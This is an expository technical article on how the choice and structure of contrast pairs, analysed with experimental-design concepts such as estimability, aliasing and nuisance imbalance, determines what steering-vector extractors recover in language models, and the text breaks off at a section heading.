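# How the structure of contrast pairs decides what a steering-vector estimator recovers

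## Steering vectors and the pairs of prompts they come from

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model generates text, to change its behaviour without changing its weights. It might make the model write more formally or flatter the user less. Researchers compute most steering vectors from examples. They collect prompts that show a concept and prompts that do not, record the model's internal state on each, and compute a direction from the states without the concept to the states with it.

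The prompts usually come in contrast pairs, each made up of a positive and a negative prompt that are meant to differ in the concept. They rarely differ in the concept alone. A formal sentence tends to be longer than an informal one and to use different words, often about a different topic, and the subtraction captures all of these differences. The resulting direction therefore depends on how the researcher chose the pairs. Statisticians study problems of this kind in the theory of experimental design, which explains how the arrangement of an experiment's conditions determines what it can measure.

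### What an activation is, and what adding to it does

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. As *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes, each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it, and the model decodes the last vector of this "residual stream" into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, each activation in the stream has 1,600 numbers.

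Since the layers themselves work by addition, a researcher can add something too. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write the operation as

$$h \to h + v,$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token and $v$ is the steering vector. Researchers often apply it at every token that the model generates. All later layers then compute from the shifted activation, and the probabilities of the next tokens shift with it. Subtracting $v$ pushes the other way, and a multiplier in front of $v$ sets the strength.

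Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that a single contrast pair can produce an effective steering vector. For the pair "Love" and "Hate", they pad the two prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, record the activations at one layer, and subtract those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiply the difference by a strength coefficient, typically below 15, add it to the same layer's activations for the user's prompt, and let the model continue. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Another vector, made by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings", raised the share of completions with wedding words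 from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

The arithmetic is easier to see in an invented model whose activations have three numbers. Suppose that "Kindly reply at your convenience" leaves the activation $(2.0,\ 0.5,\ -1.0)$ at the last token of some layer, and "text me back whenever" leaves $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.0)$. The difference is

$$(2.0,\ 0.5,\ -1.0) - (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.0) = (1.5,\ 0,\ -2.0).$$

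Adding this vector to the activation $(1.0,\ 3.0,\ 0)$ of an unrelated prompt gives $(2.5,\ 3.0,\ -2.0)$. The middle number doesn't change because the two prompts had the same value there. The other two may change because the prompts differ in formality, or because only one of the sentences starts with a capital letter, and we can't tell which from the three numbers alone.

### Why a concept might be a direction

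Adding the same vector to every activation only makes sense if a concept corresponds to roughly the same shift wherever it occurs. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of its appeal to 2013 work on word embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent single words. In that work, the step from "queen" to "king" was nearly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", which suggests that a single gender vector separates any male word from its female counterpart.

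This regularity was less consistent than the famous example suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. The evidence from language models is also mixed. Sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places all look linear in the studies that Lee and colleagues collect, but the days of the week lie on a circle. So the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, looks false. The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for any number of features that are not.

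One case in the survey bears on the choice of prompts. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained to detect "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while those trained to detect "my" and "your" pieces were right 99% of the time. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their color. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish the claim that a feature can be read off the activations from the claim that the model uses it to produce its output. A classifier can support the first claim, but the second requires an intervention, such as steering.

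### Three ways to turn pairs into one vector

Early steering methods did not use contrast pairs. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, date the line of work to 2020, when researchers adjusted activations with the help of attribute classifiers. In 2022 others searched for vectors by gradient descent, with a separate optimisation for each vector. The methods published in 2023 and 2024 needed much less computation because they ran the model on some prompts and then did a little linear algebra. The extractor is the rule that does this algebra. In the notation used here, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations of the positive and negative prompts in pair $i$, $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ is their difference, and $N$ is the number of pairs.

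**Difference of means.** Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a single pair too unreliable and averaged over hundreds:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i.$$

Their prompts are multiple-choice questions with the answer letter attached. One question, from a dataset on corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes from the developers), asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang and less formal language. The positive prompt ends in the letter for "yes", the negative prompt ends in the letter for "no", and the activation is taken at the letter's position. Both prompts mention slang, so its effect should largely cancel, leaving consent. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting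 it lowered the probability to 0.45. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, barely changed, from 0.63 without the vector to 0.60 with it. Panickssery and colleagues also report that activations always separate by whether the prompt ended in A or B, whatever the behaviour. The answer letter is therefore a nuisance factor, meaning a property of the prompts other than the concept.

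**PCA of differences.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, apply it to the pair differences. For honesty, they ask the model to pretend to be "an honest" or "a dishonest" person making statements about the world, and let the same statement follow both instructions. The extractor then returns the unit vector $w$ along which the differences are largest in total, which Siddique and colleagues write in effect as

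$$v = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w^\top d_i)^2.$$

Reversing $w$ leaves this sum unchanged, so the formula determines a line but not which direction along it is "honest". Zou and colleagues use labels to choose the sign. They also flip the sign of every other difference before the PCA. For some concepts, they pair the prompts at random, without labels, and scale each difference to a common length. Sets of 5 to 128 pairs were typically enough. Runs with so few pairs occasionally gave poor results, which they attribute to samples where the leading component captured a superficial feature of the text.

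**Linear probe.** A probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations, here to tell positives from negatives. Li and colleagues fit it as

$$p(\text{positive} \mid h) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta^\top h), \qquad v \propto \theta,$$

so that the weight vector $\theta$ is the direction in which the classifier's confidence rises fastest. A probe needs labels, but it does not need to know which positive belongs with which negative. Li and colleagues trained one for every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) on 5,918 true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The best head classified 83.3% of the held-out answers correctly. The method then shifts only the most accurate heads, by a multiple of the standard deviation along the direction.

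Later papers often cite this work as the source of steering with classifier weights. The credit is fair for the method but a little misleading about the results, because the vector between the two class means worked better than the probe weight. When Li and colleagues compared directions on LLaMA-7B, the share of answers both true and informative (strictly, the product of the two scores) rose from 30.5% to 34.8% with the probe weight and to 42.3% with the mean vector. They used the mean vector in their other experiments unless they stated otherwise, and kept the probes for choosing heads.

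Im and Li later ran the three extractors on the same contrast pairs, at the same layer of a Llama chat model. On corrigibility questions, the steered model chose the target answer 90% of the time with the difference of means, 68% with PCA of differences and 82% with a classifier. Since the pairs were the same, the gaps come from how each extractor computes its vector.

### The same recipes in 2025 and 2026

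Researchers have changed the recipes little. Siddique and colleagues included PCA and the mean difference in a software toolkit, with PCA as the default. In their test on prompts about race, a steering vector cut an automated rating of stereotyping from 7.1 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale, while a written request for fairness cut it only to 5.0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers persona vectors, which are also a difference in means between two groups and which developers use to monitor and adjust a model's character traits. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at the AI company Anthropic in which simple steering beat more complex methods in a study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues later found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude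 Sonnet 4.5, which they reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). In November 2026, *Sweep Less, Steer More* still defined its vectors as the mean difference over pairs that end in different answer letters.

### Three ways to pair the prompts

All of this leaves open where the pairs come from. Take formality as the concept. The simplest scheme for the person writing the prompts is the fixed anchor, in which one prompt stays the same on one side of every pair. The negative might always be "hey, what's up?", and the positives might be

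- "The committee will convene on Tuesday."
- "I write to enquire about the vacancy."
- "Passengers must retain their tickets."

When "hey, what's up?" is the informal prompt in every pair, nobody has to write an informal version of each formal prompt. The mean difference is then the average activation of the formal prompts minus the activation of this anchor. But the anchor is also a greeting, a question and very short, and each of these properties affects every difference.

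The two prompts in a matched pair differ, as far as possible, only in the concept. For formality, "Could you please send the invoice?" is paired with "can u send the invoice", and the writer repeats the pattern with a recipe or a photograph in place of the invoice. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a very strict version, with 100 subjects per concept in templates such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", where only the last word differs. Formality is harder to isolate because it depends on several words at once and on the punctuation.

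A crossed design deliberately varies a nuisance factor as well, so that every level of the concept occurs with every level of the nuisance. With length as the nuisance factor, the smallest version has four cells:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "Kindly reply." | "I would be most grateful if you could reply to my letter before Friday." |
| Informal | "text me" | "hey can u get back to me before friday about that thing i sent u" |

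The researcher averages the two formal cells and subtracts the average of the two informal ones. Each side has one short and one long prompt, so whatever long prompts have in common cancels. The researcher can also use the same four prompts to get a direction for length, by subtracting the short column from the long one, and compare it with the direction for formality. However, someone has to write text for every cell, including combinations that sound odd.

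### What does the vector estimate?

Any of these schemes yields a vector that can be added to an activation, but so does a carelessly chosen set of prompts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even where a concept is linear, the direction computed from a finite dataset may include other factors that happen to occur with it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If a direction for age is computed from examples in which most of the old people are men, using it to make a face older also changes the face's gender.

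*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the effect of topic imbalance in a small experiment on ten concepts. When about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics, the steering score of a mean-based vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector pointed mostly along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Using topic labels to remove the topic component raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

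Steering vectors can point in different directions even when their contrast pairs are labelled correctly. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built two vectors by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, using 80 question pairs for each, and varied which of the answers the model already favoured. The two vectors pointed in opposing directions in a two-dimensional projection.

A steering vector that changes the output in the wanted way may still estimate something other than the concept in its label. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the prompts for the same behaviours and got vectors that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. If each behaviour has a single direction, they cannot all be that direction. Testing whether a vector steers therefore leaves open what a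 given set of contrast pairs and an extractor estimate, and whether those prompts could have produced the intended direction at all.

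## Stating the wanted direction and testing whether the prompts can deliver it

The invented pair "Kindly reply at your convenience" and "text me back whenever" gave the difference $(1.5,\ 0,\ -2.0)$, which could come from formality or from the capital letter. More pairs won't separate the two if every formal prompt starts with a capital and no informal prompt does, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

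*Combinatorics of optimal designs*, by Bailey and Cameron, gives the agricultural version of this problem. Someone wants to compare seven fertilisers on seven farms with three plots each. The worst plan is to use a single, different fertiliser on each farm, because any difference in yield could then come from the soil or the climate. The list of which fertiliser goes on which plot is enough to reveal this fault before any crop is grown. Similarly, a researcher can list the properties of each prompt in the contrast pairs and use a little linear algebra to test whether the prompts can deliver the wanted direction before running the language model.

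### Activations as sums of effects

Suppose that the researcher records two properties of each prompt. The number $c$ is 1 if the prompt is formal and 0 if it is informal, and $f$ (for format) is 1 if it starts with a capital letter and 0 if it does not. The simplest model of the activation of prompt $i$ is

$$h_i = b_0 + c_i\, b_c + f_i\, b_f + e_i.$$

Here $b_0$ is the expected activation of an informal prompt without a capital, $b_c$ is the shift that formality adds, $b_f$ is the shift that the capital adds, and $e_i$ is everything else about the prompt, which averages to zero. Each of these is a vector as long as the activation. For all $n$ prompts together, the model is

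$$H = XB + E,$$

where the rows of $H$ are the activations and the rows of $B$ are the effect directions $b_0$, $b_c$ and $b_f$. The design matrix $X$ has a row for each prompt and a column for each property, after a first column of ones. For the pair above, it is

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

There are no activations in $X$. It records only what the researcher wrote.

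Statistics courses usually present this model for one measurement per unit, such as the yield of a plot. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (James and Williams, 2024) presents it this way. An activation with 1,600 numbers amounts to 1,600 such experiments on the same prompts, all with the same $X$.

The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is additivity, which means that a capital letter shifts the activation by the same $b_f$ in a formal prompt as in an informal one. The second is that the concept has one direction, so $b_c$ is the same for invoices and recipes. This is the linear representation hypothesis applied to a single concept, at one layer and on one set of prompts. If the effect varies, $b_c$ becomes an average over the prompts in the dataset, which can be useless. For example, if a researcher studying the Othello model coded the pieces as black and white instead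 of "mine" and "yours", they would average shifts that point one way when the Othello model plays black and the opposite way when it plays white. These shifts would largely cancel, and the researcher could not detect this from the design matrix.

### Writing the target as a contrast

"The formality direction" is not yet a precise target. Write $m_{cf}$ for the expected activation in a cell, so that $m_{10}$ belongs to formal prompts without a capital. A researcher might want any of these:

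- $m_{11} - m_{01}$, the effect of formality among prompts with a capital
- $m_{10} - m_{00}$, its effect among prompts without one
- $\tfrac12(m_{11} + m_{10}) - \tfrac12(m_{01} + m_{00})$, the average of the two

Each of these is a contrast, a weighted sum of cell means whose weights add up to zero, so anything all the prompts share cancels, such as the language or a fixed instruction around the text. If effects add, all three contrasts equal $b_c$. Otherwise they may be three different directions, and the researcher has to choose which one to estimate.

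The researcher also chooses what counts as a nuisance. One could reasonably treat correct capitalisation as part of writing formally, in which case the target is $m_{11} - m_{00}$ and the original pair estimates exactly that. A pair is confounded only relative to a target, so a researcher who has never written the target down can't know whether the pairs are confounded.

A target is a weighted sum of the effect directions, $\lambda^\top B$, where $\lambda$ gives the weight on each row of $B$. For the formality effect under the additive model, $\lambda = (0, 1, 0)$, so the target is $b_c$.

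### A test that needs only the design matrix

A target $\lambda^\top B$ is estimable if the researcher can find one weight for each prompt, collected in a vector $a$, such that the weighted sum of activations has the right expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}[a^\top H] = \lambda^\top B \quad \text{for every possible } B.$$

The weights must give the right answer for every possible $B$, so weights that work only if capital letters happen to have no effect don't qualify. Estimability is a weak requirement, since the errors only have to average out, but a target that fails it has no good linear estimate. Zimmerman (2020) explains in *Estimability* that a best linear unbiased estimator (the unbiased one with the smallest variance) exists exactly when the target is estimable.

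The test is whether $\lambda$ lies in the row space of $X$, meaning some weighted sum of the rows of $X$ equals $\lambda$. The quantity $\lambda^\top B$ is estimable exactly when this holds. James and Williams prove this result for a single measurement, and the following derivation extends it to whole activations.

Suppose first that $\lambda$ is such a sum, so that $\lambda^\top = a^\top X$ for some weights $a$. The errors average to zero, so

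$$\mathbb{E}[a^\top H] = a^\top X B = \lambda^\top B,$$

and these weights do the job.

Now suppose that no weighted sum of the rows equals $\lambda$. Then there is a vector $k$ with $Xk = 0$ and $\lambda^\top k \neq 0$, because the row space consists of exactly those vectors that are perpendicular to every solution of $Xk = 0$. Take any vector $t$ as long as an activation, and replace $B$ with $B + k t^\top$. The expected activations do not change:

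$$X(B + k t^\top) = XB + (Xk)\,t^\top = XB.$$

The target changes from $\lambda^\top B$ to $\lambda^\top B + (\lambda^\top k)\,t^\top$. Because $t$ was arbitrary, the target could be any vector, and the prompts would still produce the same activations. So no weights can be right for every $B$, which completes the proof.

The second half of the argument applies to any extractor, not only weighted sums. A difference of means, PCA, a linear probe or a large neural network receives the same activations under $B$ as under $B + kt^\top$, so it must return the same vector in both cases, although the right answers differ. Taking activations from a bigger model doesn't help either, because this adds columns to $H$ and $B$ but leaves $X$ unchanged, and the condition is the same for every coordinate. Only information from outside these activations can help, such as more prompts or a value for $b_f$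 from another experiment.

The documentation for the statistics software SAS likewise states that, for parameters, whether a target is estimable depends on the row space of $X$, not on the size of the effects. It also gives a numerical check from Searle's 1971 textbook, which uses a generalised inverse of $X^\top X$. An equivalent check is to append $\lambda$ to $X$ as an extra row and recompute the rank. If the rank goes up, the prompts cannot deliver the target.

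### Two cells, three cells and four

In the example, each property has two levels, so there are four cells. Capital letters are easy to vary separately from wording. Suppose that the invented model has these expected activations, where the first two rows are the original pair:

| Cell $(c, f)$ | Prompt | Expected activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | "Kindly reply at your convenience" | (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) |
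| (0, 0) | "text me back whenever" | (0.5, 0.5, 1.0) |
| (1, 0) | "kindly reply at your convenience" | (2.0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | "Text me back whenever" | (0.5, 1.5, −0.5) |

With only the cells (1, 1) and (0, 0), the rows of $X$ are $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$. Any weighted sum of them has equal second and third entries, so it can't be $(0, 1, 0)$. Subtracting the second row from the first gives $(0, 1, 1)$, so the estimable direction is $b_c + b_f$. The vector $k$ from the proof is $(0, 1, -1)$ here, so any vector can be subtracted from the formality effect and added to the capital-letter effect without changing any expected activation. Statisticians call two such effects aliased. Datasets of true and false statements, and of harmful and harmless requests, have had the same defect.

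Adding the cell (1, 0) adds the row $(1, 1, 0)$. Now $(1, 1, 0) - (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0)$, so $b_c$ is estimable, and subtracting the activations in the same way gives

$$b_c = (2.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5) - (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.0) = (1.5,\ 0,\ -0.5).$$

Similarly, $b_f = (0,\ 0,\ -1.5)$. So formality accounted for only a quarter of the original change of $-2.0$ in the third number, and the capital letter for the rest. Adding one new kind of prompt separated the two effects, which adding more of the old pairs could not have done.

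This separation depends on additivity, which three cells cannot check because they fit the three effects exactly, with nothing left over. If effects add, the activation in cell (0, 1) must be $b_0 + b_f = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5)$. The table has 1.5 as its middle number instead. The effect of a capital depends on the wording, which is called an interaction. The model then needs a further effect $b_{cf}$ that applies only when $c$ and $f$ are both 1, and it becomes

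$$h_i = b_0 + c_i\, b_c + f_i\, b_f + c_i f_i\, b_{cf} + e_i.$$

All four cells together give

$$b_{cf} = m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00} = (0,\ -1.0,\ 0).$$

In this larger model, the row-space test gives the following results:

| Cells with prompts | Estimable if effects add | Estimable with an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (0, 0) | $b_c + b_f$ | $b_c + b_f + b_{cf}$ |
| (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) | $b_c$ and $b_f$ | $b_c$ and $b_f + b_{cf}$ |
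| all four | $b_c$ and $b_f$ | $b_c$, $b_f$ and $b_{cf}$ |

In the middle row, three cells are still enough to recover $b_c$, which, with an interaction, is the effect of formality among prompts without a capital. You need the fourth cell to recover the effect among prompts with a capital or the average effect over both formats, $b_c + \tfrac12 b_{cf}$, which is $(1.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$ here. A researcher who plans to steer ordinary text with the vector probably wants one of these two effects.

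Aliasing is harder to notice when it spreads over several columns. SAS's *The Four Types of Estimable Functions* considers a regression in which the third predictor equals twice the first plus three times the second. Prompts can have this structure by accident. Suppose that some prompts open with "Dear Sir" (two words), some close with "Yours sincerely, Anna" (three words), and all have a body of the same length. The number of extra words is then

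$$2 \times \text{greeting} + 3 \times \text{sign-off}.$$

The rank test fails for the greeting effect even though no two columns of $X$ are the same, and even if the prompts include every combination of greeting and sign-off. The prompts can instead deliver the effect of the greeting plus twice the effect of a word, and the effect of the sign-off plus three times the effect of a word. A researcher who compared the columns only two at a time would miss this linear dependence. Adding a few prompts that open with "Dear Sir or Madam" removes it.

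### How much of a nuisance factor enters the difference of means

In most sets of contrast pairs, an unwanted property is more common on one side but not fully aliased with the wanted one. The additive model directly gives how far this imbalance shifts the difference of means from the wanted direction.

Let $z_{ik}$ be the value of nuisance factor $k$ for prompt $i$, with effect direction $b_k$. Write $\bar z_k^{+}$ for the average value of the factor among the positive prompts and $\bar z_k^{-}$ for its average among the negative ones. The expected mean activation of the positives is $b_0 + b_c + \sum_k \bar z_k^{+} b_k$, and that of the negatives is $b_0 + \sum_k \bar z_k^{-} b_k$. Subtracting gives

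$$\mathbb{E}[v] = b_c + \sum_k \left(\bar z_k^{+} - \bar z_k^{-}\right) b_k.$$

So each nuisance factor adds its own direction, multiplied by its average imbalance. If 80% of the formal prompts start with a capital and 20% of the informal ones do, the imbalance is 0.6, and the difference of means is expected to be $b_c + 0.6\,b_f$. With the additive effects from the three-cell example, that is

$$(1.5,\ 0,\ -0.5) + 0.6 \times (0,\ 0,\ -1.5) = (1.5,\ 0,\ -1.4).$$

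Full aliasing is the case where the imbalance is 1.

The formula requires balance only on average. This is useful for the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, where the answer letter differs within every pair. If A is the target answer in exactly half of the questions, A is equally common among the positives and the negatives, and the letter drops out of the mean. If A is the target answer in 60% of the questions, it appears in 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, and a fifth of the letter direction remains.

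An imbalance does more damage when the nuisance factor has a large effect. Suppose that the nuisance direction is perpendicular to the concept direction and $r$ times as long. With an imbalance of $\delta$, the cosine similarity between the expected vector and the concept direction is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2 r^2}}.$$

An imbalance of 0.6 gives a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the wanted direction when the two effects are equally long, and 0.49 when the nuisance effect is three times as long, so no single percentage is safe for all factors. The topic imbalance experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gives a rough idea of real proportions. Its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. If topic and concept were perpendicular and nothing else contributed, the vector's topic part was about 1.6 times as long as its concept part.

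The formula may also explain why two vectors from correct-minus-wrong pairs pointed in opposing directions in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. The nuisance factor would be whether the model already favours the answer, with direction $b_g$. When the model favours the correct answers, the imbalance is $+1$ and the vector estimates $b_c + b_g$. When it favours the wrong ones, the imbalance is $-1$ and the vector estimates $b_c - b_g$. These vectors point in opposing directions whenever $b_g$ is longer than $b_c$. If this explanation is right, the average of the two vectors would estimate correctness alone. However, this assumes that the two factors' effects are additive, and an interaction between them could also produce opposing vectors.

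### Removing an imbalance by regression

When every cell contains some prompts, the researcher can remove the bias by using least squares with a column for the nuisance factor. This method chooses the $B$ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between $H$ and $XB$, and the researcher keeps the row of $B$ for the concept.

The arithmetic is simple for 100 formal and 100 informal prompts with the 80/20 split. Of the formal prompts, 80 start with a capital and 20 do not. Of the informal ones, 20 start with a capital and 80 do not. Least squares then amounts to three steps:

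1. Among the prompts with a capital, subtract the informal mean from the formal mean.
2. Do the same among the prompts without a capital.
3. Average the two differences.

The capital letter is constant within each comparison, so its effect cancels and the expected result is $b_c$, with no contribution from $b_f$. Each prompt from the two rare cells gets four times the weight of a prompt from the common cells. Because the estimate relies so heavily on these few prompts, its variance is 56% higher than that of the plain difference of means if errors are independent. With a 99/1 split, the variance would be about 25 times that of the plain difference, and with complete aliasing the estimate cannot be computed.

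If formality and capitals interact, the procedure still gives an average of the two effects of formality, one for each capitalization format. The weights in step 3 are equal because the imbalance is symmetric. With asymmetric cell counts, least squares gives more weight to the format in which the comparison is more precise, so a researcher who wants an equal average has to estimate the two effects separately and average them.

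Another common repair is to estimate the nuisance direction and project it out of the steering vector, but this correction differs from regression. Under the additive effects from the three-cell example, the capital letter affects only the third number, so projection turns $(1.5,\ 0,\ -1.4)$ into $(1.5,\ 0,\ 0)$. This removes the contamination but also the $-0.5$ that belonged to formality, whereas regression recovers $(1.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$. Projection may still be the better choice if the aim is a vector that does not change the nuisance property, but that is a different target.

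Regression can correct only for properties that the researcher has recorded. Unrecorded properties stay in the bias formula with whatever imbalance they have. Regression also cannot repair full aliasing, although software may still report separate effects. With only the cells (1, 1) and (0, 0), infinitely many choices of $B$ fit equally well. James and Williams show that the solution then depends on which generalised inverse the program uses, but the estimable combinations do not. A routine that picks the shortest solution divides the difference $(1.5,\ 0,\ -2.0)$ equally between formality and the capital, reporting an effect of $(0.75,\ 0,\ -1.0)$ for each. A routine that drops the last redundant column assigns the whole difference to formality. Neither result estimates anything the researcher asked about, which is a good reason to run the rank test first.

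### Concepts with several values

So far formality has had two levels, but a researcher may want directions between legal, academic, chatty and slang registers. Each contrast pair compares only two registers, so the directions the researcher can estimate depend on which pairs the collection includes.

Statisticians know this problem from block designs, in which an experimenter compares treatments within small groups of similar units. Here the groups are pairs. For a prompt with register $g$ in pair $i$, the model is

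$$h = t_g + p_i + e,$$

where $t_g$ is the effect of the register and $p_i$ is whatever the two prompts in the pair share, such as their topic. Adding a constant to every $p_i$ and subtracting it from every $t_g$ changes nothing, so no single $t_g$ is estimable. Only differences between registers can be.

Bailey and Cameron (2011), in *Using graphs to find the best block designs*, draw such a design as a graph. Each register is a point, and each pair is an edge between the two registers that it compares. A difference between two registers is estimable exactly when a path of edges connects them. If there are pairs for legal and academic and pairs for academic and chatty, then

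$$t_{\text{legal}} - t_{\text{chatty}} = (t_{\text{legal}} - t_{\text{academic}}) + (t_{\text{academic}} - t_{\text{chatty}}),$$

even though no pair contains both a legal and a chatty prompt.

To see why a path is necessary, suppose that the researcher has only legal–academic pairs about contracts and chatty–slang pairs about football. If we add any vector $s$ to $t_{\text{legal}}$ and $t_{\text{academic}}$, and subtract it from $p_i$ in every pair about contracts, all the expected activations stay the same, but the difference between legal and slang changes by $s$. By the row-space argument, these pairs therefore can't identify that difference. A researcher who ignored the pairing and subtracted the mean of the slang prompts from the mean of the legal ones would still get a vector, but it would include the difference between contracts and football. Adding academic–chatty pairs on a shared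 topic connects the graph and makes every comparison estimable. Eccleston and Hedayat (1974), in *On the Theory of Connected Designs*, state the general rule for block designs: under the additive model, a design must be connected to give unbiased estimates of all the differences between treatments.

Connecting $K$ values takes at least $K-1$ kinds of pair. A fixed anchor uses exactly that many, and its graph is a star, with the anchor in the middle and an edge to every other value. Bailey and Cameron prove that stars have the lowest average variance among connected designs with $K-1$ kinds of pair, because any two values are at most two steps apart and each step adds error. With one more kind of pair, a cycle, in which each value is paired with two neighbours, has lower average variance for up to eight values. Losing any one kind of pair disconnects a star but not a cycle, which matters if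 the researcher later filters out pairs that look bad.

The graph test assumes that the anchor is a value of the concept and that its prompts share their partners' topics. A single prompt repeated in every pair cannot match the topics of all its partners. If its topic and length add a vector $q$, then the vector for value $g$ estimates $t_g - t_{\text{anchor}} - q$, plus the effects of the partner prompts' topics. Subtracting the vectors for two non-anchor values removes $q$, but $q$ remains in any comparison with the anchor itself.

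The assumption of one direction per concept is also harder to justify when a concept has many values. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways to find a representation of six concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week, in four language models. One method extends the difference of means by computing the mean activation for each value, subtracting the means in all possible pairs, and keeping the leading directions among the differences. $K$ values give $K(K-1)/2$ differences, but at most $K-1$ are independent, since each is the difference of two comparisons with a common value. Pairing every value with one common value (a star) therefore spans the same subspace in expectation as using all pairs, although the leading directions within it may differ.

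Appapogu and colleagues found that affine subspaces steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin. An affine subspace is a flat set of points that passes through an offset, here the mean activation of the positive examples. Most of the advantage came from the offset, though no method consistently beat a plain written prompt. Pair differences cannot supply this offset, because the weights in a mean add up to one, while those in a contrast add up to zero. In the pair model, the offset equals the average of the $t_g$ plus the average of the $p_i$, so it includes whatever the prompts have in common. Some of that shared content may have helped with the steering.

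## What difference of means, PCA and probes compute from the same pairs

The row-space test shows whether some weighted sum of the activations estimates the target without bias. Even when the prompts pass, an extractor can miss the target, because the three common extractors compute different things. From the same balanced pairs, the difference of means can return the formality direction, PCA the capital-letter direction, and a linear probe the formality direction minus part of the capital-letter direction. These results would differ even with unlimited data.

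### Two summaries of the pair differences

The difference of means and PCA both start from the pair differences $d_1, \dots, d_N$, and they depend on those differences only through their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (d_i - \mu)(d_i - \mu)^\top.$$

The variance of the differences along a unit vector $w$ is $w^\top C w$. An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction that $C$ scales without turning, and the scale factor (the eigenvalue) is the variance along it. The top eigenvector is the direction in which the differences vary most.

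The difference of means returns $\mu$, whose length is meaningful because adding $\mu$ once moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. PCA and probes return a direction without a meaningful length, so the researcher has to choose the steering strength separately. The researcher also has to do this after rescaling $\mu$ to unit length, as *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) does.

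PCA comes in two versions. Centred PCA subtracts $\mu$ from every difference and then maximises $w^\top C w$, so it returns the top eigenvector of $C$. Adding the same vector to every difference changes $\mu$ but leaves $C$ as it was, and the answer stays the same. Uncentred PCA skips the subtraction and maximises the average of $(w^\top d_i)^2$. To see what that average contains, write each difference as $\mu + (d_i - \mu)$ and expand the square. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

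$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w^\top d_i)^2 = (w^\top \mu)^2 + w^\top C w.$$

Uncentred PCA therefore returns the top eigenvector of $\mu\mu^\top + C$. Each of these extractors gives the same vector (up to sign, for PCA) for any two sets of pairs with the same $\mu$ and $C$, however different their prompts are.

Centred PCA can find a concept such as formality only if the concept's strength varies between pairs. If formality shifts every activation by exactly the same vector, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes, the whole shift is in $\mu$ and none of it is in $C$. Suppose instead that $d_i = s_i b_c + r_i$, where $s_i$ is the strength of formality in pair $i$ and $r_i$ is unrelated to it. Then $C$ contains the term $\operatorname{Var}(s)\, b_c b_c^\top$. This term is nonzero when, for example, the set mixes slightly formal prompts with very formal ones.

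### When PCA returns the mean direction

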